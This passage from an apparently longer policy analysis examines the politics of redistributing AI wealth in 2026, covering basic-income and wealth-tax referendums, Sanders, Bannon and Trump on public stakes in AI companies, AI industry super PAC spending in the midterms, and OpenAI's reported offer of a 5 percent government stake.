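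A town that can block a data center can also ask for something in return for accepting it, such as lower electricity bills, money for its schools or an annual payment to each household. Blocking the project redistributes nothing by itself and may reduce the money available, since the town collects no property tax on a data center that isn't built. Residents who worry about their water may not accept money, and a poor town might settle for too little. Even so, local deals of this kind seem more achievable than a national AI dividend, because the companies need the land and the voters can withhold it.

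### Votes on basic income

The largest vote on a UBI took place in Switzerland in June 2016. Citizens had collected enough signatures to force a vote on adding an unconditional basic income to the constitution. The text set no amount, but campaigners suggested 2,500 francs a month for each adult and 625 for each child. The government estimated the cost at about 208 billion francs a year, nearly a third of the country's GDP.

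Supporters of Switzerland's basic income proposal made automation one of their main arguments, and some of them marched through Zurich dressed as robots. The government and parliament recommended a "no" vote, and 76.9 percent of voters rejected the proposal. Unemployment was only a little above 3 percent, so few Swiss voters had lost work to automation, and the same was true of the Americans who heard Andrew Yang's warnings.

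In October 2025, Hamburg voted on a much smaller proposal, a trial that would have paid a basic income to up to 2,000 residents for three years and studied the results. The trial would have cost around €50 million, or about €26 per resident, but 62.6 percent of voters rejected it. On the same day, a majority voted to bring forward the city's deadline for climate neutrality to 2040, so the result didn't simply reflect a cautious mood. The cost of a full UBI can't explain it either, unless voters saw the trial as the first step toward one.

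The closest American test was Oregon's Measure 118 in 2024. It would have taxed companies' sales in the state above $25 million at 3 percent and divided the money equally among all residents, including children. Supporters expected about $1,600 per person a year, more than Sanders's AI fund would pay. More than three-quarters of voters rejected it. Leading politicians in both parties opposed it, and businesses warned that they would raise prices to cover the tax.

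The defeat of Measure 118 is a serious reason for caution about the polls that found majority support for a UBI paid for by technology or AI companies, because the measure also promised people money from large corporations. Unlike an AI tax, however, Oregon's tax would have covered supermarkets and other businesses that people use every day, and it is easier to frighten voters about the price of food than about the price of AI subscriptions.

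Swiss voters also rejected a heavy tax on the very rich in November 2025, with 78.3 percent voting against it. The youth wing of the Social Democrats had proposed a 50 percent tax on inheritances and gifts above 50 million francs to fund climate policy. Only about 2,500 taxpayers had fortunes that large. As in California, opponents warned that the rich would leave and that the other taxes they pay would be lost.

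Yet the Swiss accept their cantons' wealth taxes, which usually take less than 1 percent a year. The merely well off pay them as well as the very rich, so losing any one taxpayer has little effect on revenue. The comparison suggests that voters can accept a tax on assets if it is low, broad and familiar. But such a tax would raise far less from each billionaire, and some of the people voting for it would have to pay it.

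The table ranks these votes by the share of voters who sided with redistribution. In Washington that meant voting against repeal, and on Proposition 42 it meant voting against the ban.

| Vote | Question | Share for redistribution |
|---|---|---|
| California Proposition 3, 2026 | Make higher rates on top incomes permanent | 60.9% |
| Washington, 2026 | Keep a 9.9% tax on income above $1 million | 58% |
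| Colorado, 2026 | Replace a flat income tax with graduated rates | 51.7% |
| California Proposition 42, 2026 | Ban new taxes on financial assets | 48.8% |
| California Proposition 40, 2026 | Take 5% of billionaires' wealth once | 47.9% |
| California, 2022 | Add 1.75% to the tax on income above $2 million | 42.4% |
| Hamburg, 2025 | Run a basic-income trial | 37.4% |
| Switzerland, 2016 | Adopt a UBI | 23.1% |
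| Oregon, 2024 | Tax large companies to pay every resident | About 22% |
| Switzerland, 2025 | Tax the largest inheritances at 50% | 21.7% |

These electorates differ too much for small gaps in the table to mean anything. Swiss voters reject about nine in ten citizens' initiatives, whatever the subject. But the three basic-income votes all did worse than every American tax on the rich in the table, including the ones that lost. The winning taxes mostly paid for schools, health care and other services that voters already used, and none promised everyone a check.

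## Parties, campaign money and offers from AI companies

Californians could vote directly on a wealth tax, but the United States has no national referendums, so a federal wealth tax or public AI fund would have to get through Congress. In 2026 Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump both talked about giving the public a share of AI companies, and OpenAI discussed handing over a 5 percent stake. But left-wing and right-wing populists agree more about whom to blame than about what to do. Democrats, who won control of Congress in November, are also divided over taxing wealth.

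### Sanders and Bannon at the same conference

On September 15, 2026, Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser and a leading voice of the nationalist right, spoke one after the other at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference in Washington. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, organized the event. The institute had published 33 principles in March, including that humans must stay in charge of AI, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026).

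Bannon and Sanders both described their opponents as oligarchs. Bannon said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs," as Curi (2026) reports in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, and Sanders had by then spent more than a year on a "Fighting Oligarchy" tour. Sanders told the audience that regulating AI was neither a progressive nor a conservative issue.

Sanders and Bannon disagreed about China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology before turning to rules at home. Doing both would be hard, because a pause that each country can trust requires cooperation with the government Bannon wants to isolate.

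The speeches Curi describes were about controlling AI rather than sharing its profits. Sanders also said he and Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, would introduce a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If such a ban worked, a public fund would probably have less to distribute.

Right-wing populists lost the argument for taxing the rich inside their own party the last time they had a real chance to win it. In 2017, when Bannon worked in the White House, he pushed for a top income tax rate of at least 40 percent. Trump instead signed a law that cut the top rate from 39.6 to 37 percent.

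In The Mining Journal's *The rise of AI populism* (2026), Robert Reich, Bill Clinton's labor secretary, argues that politicians in both parties now attack the owners of AI companies more freely. He says both parties used to avoid criticizing their rich donors, with Republicans directing voters' anger at immigrants and other minorities and most Democrats directing it at Trump. Reich may be right about the change, but attacking the owners is much easier than voting to tax them.

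### What Trump wants from a public stake

In June Trump told reporters that the public could become partners in the AI boom. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he said (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). He named OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI as companies in which the government might take shares (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes*, 2026).

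He did not explain how. Neither he nor Sanders had an established legal mechanism for acquiring the shares (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). The government had recently acquired 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, but it paid with subsidies that Congress had already approved. Buying 5 percent of OpenAI at its spring valuation would cost nearly five times as much, and no comparable subsidies are available to pay for it. OpenAI would have to donate the shares, or Congress would have to fund the purchase or compel the transfer.

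Trump and Sanders both want the public to own a stake in AI companies, but for opposite reasons. Trump wants AI development to go faster, according to CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon* (2026). Sanders wants the government to have a shareholder's votes partly so it can slow the companies down.

| Camp | Sharing the gains | Controlling AI |
|---|---|---|
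| Sanders and his allies | Half of every large AI company, with annual payments, or taxes to fund public jobs | Government votes in the companies, a ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China |
| Bannon | Higher taxes on the rich in the past, but no public stake among his September demands | Tougher rules at home and no American technology for China |
| Trump | A public stake of unstated size | Faster development, although his administration has held back particular models |
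| Newsom | A federal minimum tax on the very rich and studies of universal basic capital | Some state safety rules, after he vetoed a broader bill in 2024 |
| Local opponents of data centers | Lower electricity bills, or nothing | No data center in their town |

Sanders can find different allies on the right for restricting AI and for public ownership. Bannon's supporters could help him pass restrictions, and Trump could help him pass a public stake, though Trump would presumably remove the powers that Sanders considers essential.

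Democrats would have their own reasons to distrust a deal with Trump. If the president controlled the shares, he could use them to reward friendly companies and pressure the rest. Democrats might accept a stake without voting rights, or one that belonged to individual citizens, but most of the left would see that as a small part of what it wanted. Republican legislators would have to accept government ownership of private companies, which their party has opposed for generations, though Trump's endorsement would help with their voters.

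### Democrats after the midterms

Anger over data centers helped Democrats in several important races in November, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). The most striking was in South Carolina, where Annie Andrews beat the Republican Darline Graham, whom she had called "Data Center Darline," and became the first Democrat to win a Senate race in the state since 1998. But Democrats did very well almost everywhere, and voters cared much more about the cost of living than about AI, so it is hard to say how many votes the nickname won her.

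Democrats have found it easiest to agree on charging data centers more. GZERO Media notes that Abigail Spanberger won the Virginia governorship in 2025 after linking high utility bills to data centers and promising to make them pay their "fair share" for electricity. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, promised to make data centers pay more tax. Such promises address the cost of living and few Democrats have a reason to oppose them, but they are much less radical than a guaranteed income. Before the midterms, GZERO Media judged that Democrats had no coherent strategy on AI.

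The party is divided mainly over wealth. Elizabeth Warren, the Massachusetts senator, has called for new taxes on wealth and data centers so that Americans share in the gains from AI, according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks*. Graham Platner began his Senate campaign in Maine by saying the enemy was "the oligarchy." New York State's legislature passed a tax on second homes worth more than $5 million. New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, had promoted the tax in a video filmed outside a hedge-fund billionaire's penthouse.

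Gavin Newsom uses some of the same language. He warned that "the pitchforks" had already arrived and that resentment of billionaires and automation would dominate the 2026 and 2028 elections. Yet he helped defeat California's wealth tax. His alternative, a federal minimum tax on the very rich, lets him campaign against billionaires nationally without having taxed the ones in his state. If it counted only each year's gains as income, it would also raise less than a wealth tax from a founder whose company had stopped growing.

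Axios reports that possible 2028 presidential candidates are courting Warren, presumably because they think her supporters will matter in the primaries. The next Democratic nominee will therefore probably promise some kind of higher tax on the very rich. A promise of a wealth tax is much less certain, and any rival can argue that such a tax is too risky after Proposition 40 lost in California.

Congress's rules make that disagreement more important. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, but Democrats could pass taxes and spending with a simple majority through budget reconciliation. This procedure excludes measures that have only an incidental effect on the budget. A token tax could probably qualify, but the Senate might have to strip out the commission through which Sanders wants to influence AI companies. Trump, who is president until January 2029, could veto the rest. After that,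 a Democratic president with a narrow Senate majority would need the votes of almost every Democratic senator, as Joe Biden did when Joe Manchin ended the expanded child tax credit.

As of early December 2026, Sanders's fund, Casar's token tax and Andrea Salinas's electricity tax are still bills. Any not passed before the new Congress convenes on January 3 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. A Democratic majority can give them hearings and perhaps votes, which would force other Democrats to take a position. But there is broader agreement that Congress should regulate AI (KERA News, 2026) than on how to divide the money.

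### Twenty-seven million dollars and one seat in Manhattan

The AI industry's campaign spending in 2026 was mostly about regulation. It went largely through super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that its biggest donors included Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run a venture capital firm and gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna.

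A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave the network $1 million. His company, Anthropic, has given millions more to an affiliated nonprofit, on the condition that it not spend the money on elections.

The networks' largest battle was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, the legislator who proposed an "AI Dividend," had also co-written the RAISE Act, a New York law that requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans. Leading the Future spent about $8 million to defeat him. Groups that favor regulation spent $19 million to help him, according to Rogelberg (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. Stan puts Public First's share at about $15 million, and Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending at $21.3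 million. The totals differ at least partly because Rogelberg includes more groups.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who got 39 percent of the vote. The result was not a clear win for Leading the Future, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue the same AI rules. In his victory speech, he told both companies that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them. The AI money may not have changed the result, since Lasher had been the favorite and had $10 million of help from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor. The race also doesn't show how popular Bores's dividend was, because the two sides were fighting over his record on safety.

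Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that this kind of spending is partly a signal to other politicians that Leading the Future will target them if they lead a push for regulation without the industry. The signal can work even if the spending doesn't decide a single race, because it can deter legislators from writing bills, though nobody can count the bills it prevents. But ignoring it is less risky if voters admire a candidate for being targeted.

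### Why the industry spent less in November

After the primaries, the AI groups largely avoided close races. Sledge found that they had put $50.7 million into primaries, but by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future received no new donations between July and September (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give the group a second $25 million and called the matter a distraction (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). In October, Sam Altman said AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

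In all, AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats. The most they spent on a competitive general election was $4.8 million, for Graham in South Carolina. Most of the Republicans either network backed in the closest races lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites.

Their record had looked much better earlier in the year. By midsummer, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, as had every candidate Public First supported except Bores, CNBC reported. But many of these candidates would have won anyway. Leading the Future copied the methods of the cryptocurrency industry, whose overall win rate was misleading for the same reason. The industry's main super PAC won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White,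 2026).

*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that crypto and AI groups backed the losing side in nine of the 12 competitive races decided by the morning after the election. About two-thirds of the $250 million came from crypto, so this is weak evidence about AI money in particular. The losing candidates were also mostly Republicans in a Democratic year, so although the spending failed to save them, it did not necessarily cause their defeat.

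The 2026 elections give neither supporters nor opponents of redistribution much reason for comfort, because AI companies were spending to influence rules that might cost them some revenue, while Sanders's bill would take shares worth $7 trillion. A $1 billion campaign against the bill would be worthwhile for shareholders even if it reduced the chance of passage by only 0.015 percentage points. In California, where about a seventieth as much was at stake, billionaires spent $378 million.

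The industry would also be more united against Sanders's bill than it was over safety rules. OpenAI's president and Anthropic funded opposite sides of that dispute, but the owners of both companies would lose half their stake under the bill, as would the owners of chipmakers and cloud providers that stayed out of the Bores race. Public First's donors might still support a smaller tax, but they seem very unlikely to fund a campaign for this one.

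### OpenAI's 5 percent

On July 2, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a 5 percent stake and had proposed that other American AI companies do the same. Reuters could not immediately confirm the report (*OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake*, 2026), and it was unclear whether the other companies would agree. In June, Tech Times had described Anthropic as not taking up the idea of donating shares.

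A public fund modeled on Alaska's would hold the OpenAI shares and could pay dividends to citizens, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026). The arrangement would probably need an act of Congress.

Altman's stated reason is that public ownership is the best way to share the gains from AI (The Irish Times, *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake*, 2026). There are good reasons to believe him. He proposed his levy on large companies, payable in shares, in a 2021 essay, before ChatGPT existed and when hardly anyone in Washington was threatening to tax AI. He also helped pay for a large American trial of a guaranteed income. A 5 percent stake in OpenAI alone would be worth only $125 per American, so someone who sincerely wanted a useful public fund would ask other companies to contribute, as OpenAI did. In the spring,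 OpenAI's foundation committed $250 million to help workers and communities cope with disruption and to test ways of sharing the gains.

There is also a good case that the 5 percent was a concession. The report came weeks after Sanders published a bill to take 50 percent, and while the government was deciding which models companies could release. OpenAI had just delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. Anthropic had suspended access to its most advanced models because of a government order, which the administration lifted two days before the Financial Times story. Both companies were preparing to go public, when uncertainty about regulation is particularly expensive.

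OpenAI more plausibly made the offer to win the administration's goodwill than out of fear of Sanders's bill alone. Giving up 5 percent to avoid losing 50 percent benefits shareholders only if it cuts the chance of the larger loss by more than 10 percentage points, and the bill's chance of becoming law under Trump was surely already much lower than 10 percent. But if a friendlier government prevented delays that would have reduced OpenAI's value by more than 5 percent, shareholders would come out ahead.

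Zuckerman (2026) argues in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that AI companies may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. Insurance against the last could be valuable, because a government that owned part of OpenAI and had promised citizens a dividend would find it awkward to let the company fail.

Amodei is unusually open about the defensive motive. In a January 2026 essay, he made what he called a pragmatic argument to other billionaires for higher taxes on AI wealth. If they don't support a good version, he wrote, they will get "a bad version designed by a mob," Axios reports. This is nearly Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of concessions, and Amodei is one of the people who would be making them. The argument doesn't make him insincere, since he was trying to persuade people who might not care about fairness. In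 the same essay, he wrote that Anthropic's founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. But unlike a tax, a pledge lets the donors decide where the money goes.

Other billionaires have made offers that would cost them less. Jeff Bezos wants the lower-earning half of Americans to pay no federal income tax, but says that doubling his own taxes wouldn't help a teacher in Queens. Musk has called for a federal "universal high income" and argues that robots will produce enough growth to prevent inflation. Altman is now more interested in giving people access to AI computing power than in a fixed cash payment. All of these offers could be sincere, but none requires a tax on existing fortunes.

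A company's future behavior would reveal more about its motives than its essays do.

- **Conditions.** If OpenAI asked for protection from state laws, lawsuits or later taxes in exchange for the shares, the gift would look like a purchase.
- **Timing.** A sincere donor would keep offering after the government stopped holding up its products. A company making a concession would lose interest.
- **Waiting for others.** OpenAI could put shares in an independent trust for the public without waiting for Congress or its rivals. Its investors might object that this put the company at a disadvantage, so a refusal would prove little, but going ahead would be strong evidence of sincerity.
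- **Permanence.** Altman's own levy would give the public about 5 percent of a company in two years and would then continue. If OpenAI now supported a single gift of 5 percent as a replacement for the levy, it would be offering much less than he once proposed.

It is too early to apply the first two tests, because the July reports describe early talks and it is unclear whether those talks continued into the autumn. The fund was still hypothetical when Zuckerman wrote about it.

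The effect of the companies' offers may matter more than the motive. Their support would make it safer for cautious politicians to back a public stake, and Republicans could call it a partnership rather than a seizure. A small fund could grow, as the income tax did. It could also satisfy just enough people to end the demand for anything larger, in which case it would save shareholders far more than it cost them, whatever Altman intended.

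### Would a public owner protect the companies?

A government that owns shares in a company profits when the company does well, so it has a reason to regulate the company leniently. Abdullahi (2026) raises this conflict in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. The administration that was discussing shares in OpenAI was also deciding when the company could release its models.

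A small stake creates only a modest conflict in purely financial terms, because the government already profits from successful companies through taxes. It can collect 21 cents of each extra dollar of profit in corporate income tax. A 5 percent stake would add about 4 cents from the remaining 79, even if the company paid out all its after-tax profits as dividends. With half the shares, as Sanders proposes, the government would get about 60 cents of each dollar.

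Owning shares in AI companies, unlike taxing them, would also give the government a reason to favor some over others. It collects corporate tax from whichever company wins, but if it owned part of OpenAI and none of a startup, it would gain from rules that only a large company could afford to follow. A fund with equal stakes in all the leading companies would remove the favoritism among them, but the government would still be tempted to protect them all from newcomers or from free models that anyone can download.

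American states have already had this problem with tobacco. In 1998 they settled lawsuits over the cost of treating smokers in return for annual payments from cigarette companies. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict for misleading smokers. The company warned that it might not be able to make its next payment to the states. Because state budgets depended on that money, dozens of state attorneys general sided with the company their states had sued and asked for a smaller bond. The judge reduced it.

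Sanders's commission would address the conflict directly, but only while its members resisted pressure from a Congress that wanted to spend the dividends. Holding non-voting shares in a fund that regulators couldn't control would protect against political meddling, but would leave the temptation to go easy on the companies.

Putting the shares in individual accounts would move the temptation from officials to voters. If every American owned an equal part of a 5 percent stake in the companies Sanders wants to tax, each person's shares would be worth about $2,000, and a safety rule that cut the companies' value by a fifth would cost each person about $400 on paper. With a 50 percent stake, it would cost about $4,100 each, or more than $16,000 for a family of four. Most Americans want the government to be able to block a risky AI system, but some might reconsider if blocking one cost them that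 much.
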